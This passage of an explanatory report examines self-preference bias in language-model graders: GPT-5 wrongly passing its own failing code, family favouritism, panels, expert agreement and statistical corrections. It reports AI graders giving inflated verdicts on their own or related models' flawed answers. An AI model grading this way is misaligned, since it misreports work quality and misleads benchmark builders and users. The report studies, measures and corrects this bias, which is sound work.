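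### How GPT-5 can be 97% accurate and still favour itself

GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench and still get 97% of its verdicts right because it judged few failures of its own. Its programs passed about 94% of the tests, leaving only 337 failures. It wrongly passed 128 of these, a false positive rate of 38%, which is 20 times its average of 1.9% for unrelated models. But it gave nearly 70,000 verdicts in total, so those 128 mistakes lowered its accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

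GPT-5's errors in grading its own answers have a modest effect on its score. Passing 38% of its own failures adds about 2.2 points, compared with 0.1 if it had judged itself as it judged unrelated models. The ratio between these figures is so large mainly because GPT-5 is very good at finding other models' mistakes.

Some of the gap may not be favouritism, because strong models tend to make subtle mistakes that any grader would find harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own output as Claude Sonnet's, and 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. This control is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test and one failure can still be easier to spot, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

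Recognition may contribute to the bias. Nine open-weight graders also guessed whether they had written each program. On their own programs, their combined ratio was 1.88 when they recognised the program as theirs and 0.72 when they did not. Removing models' names from the answers is sensible, but it would not have prevented this recognition.

### Medical answers without a ground truth

No program can decide whether a medical answer is suitably cautious, so for HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five graders, one from each model family, as the truth. This verdict is a consensus of models rather than people. One of the five graders, GPT-oss-120B, is related to GPT-5. When the researchers left it out, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

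Five of the 12 graders had ratios below 1, four of them significantly. Both Llama models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 4B were more likely to catch their own failures than those of unrelated models.

To find the effect on scores, Pombal and colleagues compared each grader's scores with those from the majority vote and subtracted the grader's average leniency. GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points out of 100. It was already 8 points ahead of the next model, so it would have come first anyway, but a 4.6-point bonus could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models.

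Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points. On the published figures, that lifts it from tenth place to fifth, just behind GPT-5. General leniency towards weak answers can't explain this, because the two Llama models had lower true scores and gained less than 2 points each. But few builders would choose such a small model as their grader, so 4 or 5 points is a better guide to the practical risk.

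Pombal and colleagues estimated which features of a criterion made a grader more likely to miss a failure in its own answer. Compared with criteria that had no theme tag, the communication theme multiplied the odds of such a miss by 6.5, although the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 38. The emergency referrals and global health themes each roughly doubled the odds. Negative criteria, which describe a fault, raised them by only 8%.

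The results only partly support the researchers' description of the vulnerable topics as subjective. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the aspect of the answer it assesses, and criteria on communication quality were no more affected than those on accuracy. Benchmark builders would do better to measure which criteria are graded with bias than to assume it will be the subjective ones.

### When a grader is right to prefer its own answer

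A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. If a grader passes 90% of its own answers and 70% of a rival's, and experts would pass the same shares, the gap is not evidence of bias. Separating deserved preference from bias requires a ground truth, such as code tests or expert verdicts. The self-preference ratio does this by comparing the grader's verdicts only on criteria that the answers truly failed to meet.

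*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that when strong graders prefer their own answers on checkable tasks, the preference is mostly justified because those answers are correct.

Even when a grader is lenient towards its own wrong answers, the cause may be lack of ability rather than favouritism. A model that got a question wrong probably can't identify the right answer, so it might accept a wrong answer from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using models of matched ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed significant self-preference.

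When answers are equally good, a grader can still favour its own or mark them down. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 graders and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias, so an average over all 20 would have hidden the bias in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the strongest preferences for its own answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own down the most.

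Other experiments found little or no self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports no clear effect when four models revised text to meet checkable instructions. Guey and Bougault, cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used a program to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families. But their test could not rule out effects of up to 13 points, more than the gap between many leading models.

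There is no standard correction for self-preference, because its size depends on the grader and the task, and newer versions of a model may behave differently from the ones in these studies.

### Preferences that related models share

Using a grader that isn't a candidate doesn't help much if a related model is. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass an incorrect solution by GPT-oss-120B as one by an unrelated model. For GPT-oss-120B, the same ratio was 9 for GPT-5's incorrect solutions and 6 for its own. This suggests both that the two models favour each other and that GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot.

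Models that judge images and text show similar patterns. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), models built on Qwen favoured one another's outputs in 9 of 12 pairings. All the graders also preferred their own outputs, with or without a reference, although supplying one changed the size of the bias in most cases.

Companies also train models on text written by another company's model, a practice called distillation. Pombal and colleagues cite *Preference leakage* (Li et al., 2025), in which graders favoured models trained on data those graders had generated. Benchmark builders can't easily check for such links, because developers do not always disclose where their training data came from. Pombal and colleagues treat models as related only if they share a family name, and they consider how to measure relatedness an open question.

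Models may also share preferences without any such link. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-examined the claim that models prefer text by other models to text by people. It compared how different models chose among texts by different models and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. It also cites work by Ross and colleagues, who inferred the rules by which Gemini, GPT and Claude choose between pieces of web content and found that between 79% and 84% of the rules were common to all three.

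Any preference that models share would matter most in a benchmark that compares them with people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests that use tasks Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and hold models to the same standards as people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. A model grader that favoured model-written work in general might have passed some of them.

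Such a general preference would raise all the candidates' grades by similar amounts. Unlike self-preference, which can change the ranking of candidates, it would leave their order mostly intact, but it would make them look closer to human professionals than they are. That would be a serious problem for a benchmark such as GDPval, which compares models' deliverables with those of experts.

### Mixed panels, pooled tests and filters

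A common remedy is to replace the single grader with a panel of models from several companies. ERI averaged the scores of three graders. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five, taking the largest model from each of five families. The table gives the self-preference ratios on LiveCodeBench.

| Answers by | Same model grading alone | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
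| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel cut GPT-5's advantage by about four fifths. Some of the advantage remained partly because GPT-5 still had a vote, which decided the verdict whenever the other four graders split evenly. The graders also made some of the same mistakes. On tests that every candidate had failed, "fail" was always the correct verdict, and the graders agreed more often than expected by chance, so the extra agreement must come from passing the same bad programs.

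The measure also reflects how visible a model's mistakes are, which probably helps explain the low ratios for Gemma and Llama. A panel has no reason to be prejudiced against Gemma, so it probably caught Gemma's failures more often because they were obvious. Likewise, part of GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 probably comes from mistakes that are hard for anyone to see.

Pombal and colleagues recommend accurate graders for a panel and, to a lesser extent, graders from different families. Accuracy is desirable, but their analysis doesn't show that it reduces self-preference. They compared a panel's composition with the average of its members' self-preference ratios, not with the ratio for the panel's joint verdict, and more accurate members had higher ratios. Dropping any grader from the same family as a candidate would be a more direct safeguard, but if the candidates come from every large developer,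 few good graders may be left.

More reasoning did not help. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high, a difference well within the margin of error, and Claude Sonnet's stayed close to 1.6 at every setting from low to high.

Removing the criteria on which graders disagreed most reduced self-preference on IFEval. But those criteria may be the ones that separate good answers from adequate ones, so sending them to an expert is safer than dropping them automatically.

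Using several models to write a test also reduces self-bias. Yuan and colleagues had several models combine their lists of subjects, paraphrase one another's questions and compare answers before settling on a reference answer. In mathematics, these steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling questions from several models lowered it to 0.022, and giving less weight to the models whose tests looked most biased lowered it to 0.014. The pooled and weighted test also correlated better with the human benchmark, at 0.94 instead of 0.79.

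Most of that improvement comes from dilution. If three models write equal shares of a test, each can favour itself on only a third of the questions. The remaining advantage is roughly equal among those three, but a candidate that wrote no questions doesn't have it, so the pooled test can still be unfair to that candidate.

Builders can also leave the verdicts alone and adjust for family ties afterwards. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, uses several graders and fits a logistic regression to their individual verdicts:

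log-odds of "unacceptable" = constant + effect of a shared family + effect of the grader + effect of the candidate.

The grader's term accounts for how strict the grader is overall, and the candidate's term estimates the candidate's quality with family bias removed. Individual graders seemed to favour models from their own family, but the adjusted ranking of the candidates was consistent with the original one.

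This adjustment assumes that a shared model family has the same effect on every grader. The HealthBench ratios cast doubt on that, since GPT-5 favoured itself and Llama 4 Maverick did the reverse. Pombal and colleagues fitted one average effect to all their graders on HealthBench, and it was indistinguishable from zero because the two tendencies cancelled out. A builder with enough verdicts should estimate the effect separately for each grader, using answers for which experts or code have already established the correct grades.

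## Checking a model grader against experts and correcting its errors

To measure a grader's bias, a builder needs to know the right grades for at least some answers. The usual check starts with a random sample of answers from every candidate model. Two or more experts grade each answer independently, without seeing the model grader's grades. The model grades the same answers using the instructions and settings from the real run. The builder then compares how closely the model agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with one another.

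Running the grader several times is cheaper than having experts check it, but only shows whether its scores are consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average scores from nine people. The people agreed closely with each other, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

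### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5, for the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI released. In each comparison, an expert or the grader gives 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. With H for the expert's score and A for the grader's, agreement is

1 − |H − A|.

The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%. Neither figure corrects for chance. A grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%.

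The grader agreed with experts less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with models' tendency to favour their own answers. That is plausible, but agreement rates don't show whether a grader is too generous or too harsh, so low agreement could also mean that it was too harsh on these models. Agreement is also harder for any two graders when the model is strong. If the professional's work wins 85% of the time, two graders who each picked it at random 85% of the time would agree on 74.5% of comparisons. If it wins half the time, two graders who each picked it at random half the time would agree on only 50%. A better test of favouritism would be to subtract the experts' average score for each model from the grader's.

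The 65.7% figure also excludes 12 tasks that the grader could not mark reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and had trouble with some fonts and non-speech sounds.

### How far expert disagreement limits a grader

A perfect grader might agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because only the expert's verdict would contain human error. The five-point gap between the two GDPval figures may therefore understate how far the grader is from perfect.

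If we ignore ties and assume that every comparison has a right answer, which each expert misses independently at the same rate, then two experts who agree 70.8% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with an expert about 82% of the time. At the other extreme, experts might be unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest because neither deliverable is better. In that case, no grader could agree with an expert more than 70.8% of the time. The automated grader is therefore between 5 and 17 percentage points below the highest agreement possible. Having more experts judge each comparison would narrow this range, because repeated even splits would suggest that neither deliverable is better.

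HealthBench has a much larger set of expert verdicts, which its developers used to check its grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion, usually two verdicts per combination. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always output "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

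This is good evidence that the grader is reliable on those criteria. But HealthBench has tens of thousands of other criteria, and a grader that correctly judges whether an answer is suitably cautious may still misjudge a criterion about a particular drug dose.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. Differences between individuals accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on those in between. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Checking conversations for clarity could therefore raise the ceiling on agreement a little, although these problems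 explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Equal treatment of different providers

A grader can agree well with experts overall and still mark one company's models more leniently than another's. ProfBench measures this with a bias index. Wang and colleagues took the share of criteria that the grader marked as met and subtracted the share that experts marked as met, separately for answers by o3, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4. The index is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest. The table gives the results for some of the graders, in percentage points.

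| Grader | o3 | R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | +1.6 | −1.4 | +0.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed effort | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

GPT-4.1 scores all three models about five points too high, so it would preserve the gaps between them but overstate how good they are. GPT-4.1 nano marks down o3 far more than the other two, even though it comes from the same company as o3, so a shared developer does not guarantee favouritism.

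Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as ProfBench's grader, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style and low effort for everything else. A full check with it costs $0.70, compared with $41.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did equally well on macro F1 minus the bias index. They chose this mix of effort levels after seeing results on the same data, so its bias index of 0.5 is probably somewhat lower than it would be on new data. The index also covers reports from only three models. Wang and colleagues then used the grader on dozens of models, including GPT-OSS-120B itself, and the index doesn't show how it grades its own reports.

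A grader's total can also be close to the experts' total even when many of its verdicts are wrong. The chosen grader's macro F1 is 78.7%, so its false passes and false fails must largely cancel out. They may not cancel out when it grades a much stronger or weaker candidate.

### Correcting an observed score

If the builder knows a grader's error rates, simple algebra can remove their effect on the score. With p for the share of criteria that a candidate truly meets and q for the share that the grader marks as met, the relation given earlier is

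q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives q − FPR = p × (TPR − FPR), and therefore

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and epidemiologists have used it since. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model graders.

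Suppose a grader gives two candidate models, A and B, the same score of 70%. It correctly marks 95% of met criteria as met for both, but it marks unmet criteria as met more often for model B.

| | Observed score | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 95% | 20% | 0.50 / 0.75 | 66.7% |
| Model B | 70% | 95% | 30% | 0.40 / 0.65 | 61.5% |

Model A is really five points better. The tie came from the grader, which wrongly passed more of B's failures.

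An imperfect grader gives the right overall pass rate only when its false passes and false fails cancel out. This happens when a candidate's true pass rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 80% with model A's TPR and FPR. The grader overstates the pass rate of candidates below that level and understates it for those above.

The formula treats expert verdicts as the truth, so errors in them distort the corrected score. Suppose a candidate meets 80% of its criteria, the grader makes no mistakes, and experts get one verdict in ten wrong. The experts would mark 26% of the criteria as failed, including some that the candidate met. Correctly passing those would give the grader an apparent false positive rate of 31%, and the correction would lower the candidate's score from 80% to 74%, the score that a single expert would have given. A second expert can help by rechecking verdicts, but the builder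 should select those verdicts at random. Rechecking only the verdicts on which expert and grader differ leaves their shared mistakes in place and makes the grader look better than it is.

### Why each candidate needs its own error rates

Estimating the error rates once and using them for every candidate would save a lot of expert time. But if A and B share the same rates, the corrected gap between them is simply

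(q_A − q_B) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction widens the observed gap between the candidates, but it never changes which one is ahead if the grader is better than chance. If the grader has ranked them in the wrong order, the correction makes the error larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 717 multiple-choice biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning without seeing the final answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate error rates and the rest to test the corrections. The estimates below are medians over resampled data, so subtracting one from another does not always give the exact gap reported.

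| | Gemma | Qwen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Grader's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The grader marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models with the same error rates therefore put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that contained only values with the wrong sign. Using separate rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. It was this wide because the formula divides by the difference between the grader's true and false positive rates, which was only nine points for Gemma.

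PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference) handles a weak grader better. It starts with the experts' pass rate on the labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (grader's rate on the test answers − grader's rate on the labelled sample).

The weight λ shrinks when the grader's verdicts carry little information, so the estimate relies more on the experts. The grader got the order right here but overstated the gap.

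This test was hard because the grader had to judge the reasoning, while the correct label depended on the chosen letter, which a model can get right through bad reasoning. That mismatch partly explains the grader's low accuracy. But the shared correction also failed in mathematics, where the grader did much better. The models' true scores there were 0.3 points apart. The raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the correction widened the gap to 8.9 points. The difference in the grader's accuracy between the two models was not statistically significant, so a builder who had tested for a difference might still have used the shared correction.

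Related models can share one set of error rates if labels from each model show that the rates are close. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a more flexible method for pairwise comparisons. It treats family bias as overconfidence about one group of answers and corrects such groups together, including some that nobody named in advance. In the paper's tests, this reduced the bias and made the grader more accurate.

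### How many labels the correction needs

The corrected score is uncertain because the builder has only a sample of grader verdicts and a sample of expert labels. Let n be the number of grader verdicts, m₁ the number of labels that experts marked as met and m₀ the number that they marked as not met. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)².

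For model A, suppose the grader gives 2,000 verdicts and experts label 100 met and 100 unmet criteria:

- Grader verdicts: 0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 = 0.000105.
- True positive rate: 0.667² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 = 0.000211.
- False positive rate: 0.333² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 100 = 0.000178.
- Variance: 0.000494 / 0.75² = 0.000878.

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.0296, and 1.96 times that is 5.8 points. Model A's estimated true score is 66.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.9% to 72.5%. Grading more answers with the model grader would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert labels. The real interval is wider if many of the verdicts concern the same answers, since a grader that misreads an answer may get several of its criteria wrong at once. Resampling whole tasks instead of single verdicts accounts for this.

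With the same number of labels for model B, the margin on the gap between the two models is 9.4 points, nearly twice the gap. Ignoring the grader and having experts mark 200 random verdicts for each model would give the same margin. The correction removed the bias but made the comparison no more precise than expert marking alone.

Whether a grader saves expert time depends on its accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat using expert-style labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for graders.

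### When the error rates are only bounded

Sometimes a builder knows only a range for an error rate. Suppose the grader passes 70% of a candidate's criteria, its true positive rate is 95%, and its false positive rate is between 20% and 30%. The true score then lies between 61.5% and 66.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to combine such bounds with expert labels.

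Their method builds on maximum likelihood, which finds the values of p, TPR and FPR that make all the observed verdicts most probable. Unlike the correction formula, it also uses the pass rate in the experts' sample, which helps a great deal if that sample is random. The table shows what the published variance formulas give for models A and B, again with 2,000 grader verdicts each.

| Method | Margin for model A, 200 labels | Margin for the gap, 200 labels per model | Labels per model to detect the 5.1-point gap |
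|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±6.5 | ±9.4 | about 670 |
| Correction formula | ±5.8 | ±9.4 | about 1,490 |
| Maximum likelihood | ±4.5 | ±6.8 | about 380 |

PPI++ should be about as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. With few labels, however, maximum likelihood can give estimates of the grader's error rates that are far from the truth. The constrained version therefore limits each rate to a plausible range. By default, Shen and colleagues use a 75% credible interval calculated from the expert labels, which has a 75% chance of containing the true rate given those labels and no earlier information. If a grader wrongly passed 20 of 100 unmet criteria, its estimated false positive rate would have to lie between about 16% and 25%. The range narrows as experts label more answers.

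In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the constraints cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without them, roughly the same improvement as 10% more expert labels would give. Grouping the answers by the grader's confidence and estimating its error rates separately for each group brought the reduction to about 30% in the best case, mostly when labels were scarce. Because the constraints alone help only a little, a builder would usually do better to collect a few more labels than to refine them.

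Collecting more grader verdicts also won't fix a wrong bound. If the true false positive rate is 35% and the builder assumes it is at most 30%, the estimate will stay wrong but look more certain. Bounds from an older benchmark or another candidate are therefore risky. For strong candidates, an error in the true positive rate matters most because they meet most of their criteria. Shen and colleagues tested only verdicts with two outcomes and did not try the method on long professional rubrics.

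### What a benchmark should disclose

Readers can't make these corrections without the grader's error rates, and most benchmarks publish only its raw scores. Fiedler recommends that benchmark builders report whether scores are raw or corrected, how many labels they used, whether candidates shared those labels, and the grader's error rates with confidence intervals. When those rates are poor or differ between candidates, he advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the method that gives the best-looking estimate.

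Official guidance on reporting is recent. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which focuses on automatic grading, often by a language model. Guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is consistent with both and proposes principles for all evaluators, from model developers to independent researchers.

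Because such guidance is voluntary, builders still choose how much to disclose about how they used a model in their benchmark. The following entries, which use invented figures, would let a reader judge whether the benchmark is circular.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Which model did which job | Model X, version of 3 May, checked clarity; model Y graded; neither drafted tasks |
| What experts did with its suggestions | Accepted 410 of 1,130 real suggestions and 3 of 50 planted wrong ones |
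| Who wrote the references | 180 by experts alone, 20 by experts who edited a draft by model X |
| The grader's errors for each candidate | Model A: TPR 95%, FPR 20%, from 100 met and 100 unmet criteria |
| Results under a second grader | Model A leads by 5 points under Y and by 1 point under Z |

A reader could use the third entry to compare model X's score on the 20 references it drafted with its score on the other 180. The planted suggestions in the second entry show whether the experts checked the advice they accepted.

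Grading with a second model can show how much a conclusion depends on the first. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade three research agents on 65 questions with 931 criteria.

| Agent | Claude's score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% |

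Both graders ranked the agents in the same order, but the lead of Gemini's agent over OpenAI's was statistically significant only when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded (p = 0.003, against 0.219 when Gemini graded). An earlier evaluation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 had put OpenAI's agent slightly ahead. A builder who reported only one grader's scores would have shown readers either a clear winner or a near tie, depending on the grader.

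The second grader should come from a company that made neither the first grader nor any leading candidate, if such a grader exists. If builders publish every verdict along with the answers and rubrics, readers can also try a grader of their choice. Builders who keep their tasks private to stop models from training on them can't release all of this, but they can still publish the counts of right and wrong verdicts for each candidate, which reveal nothing about the tasks.
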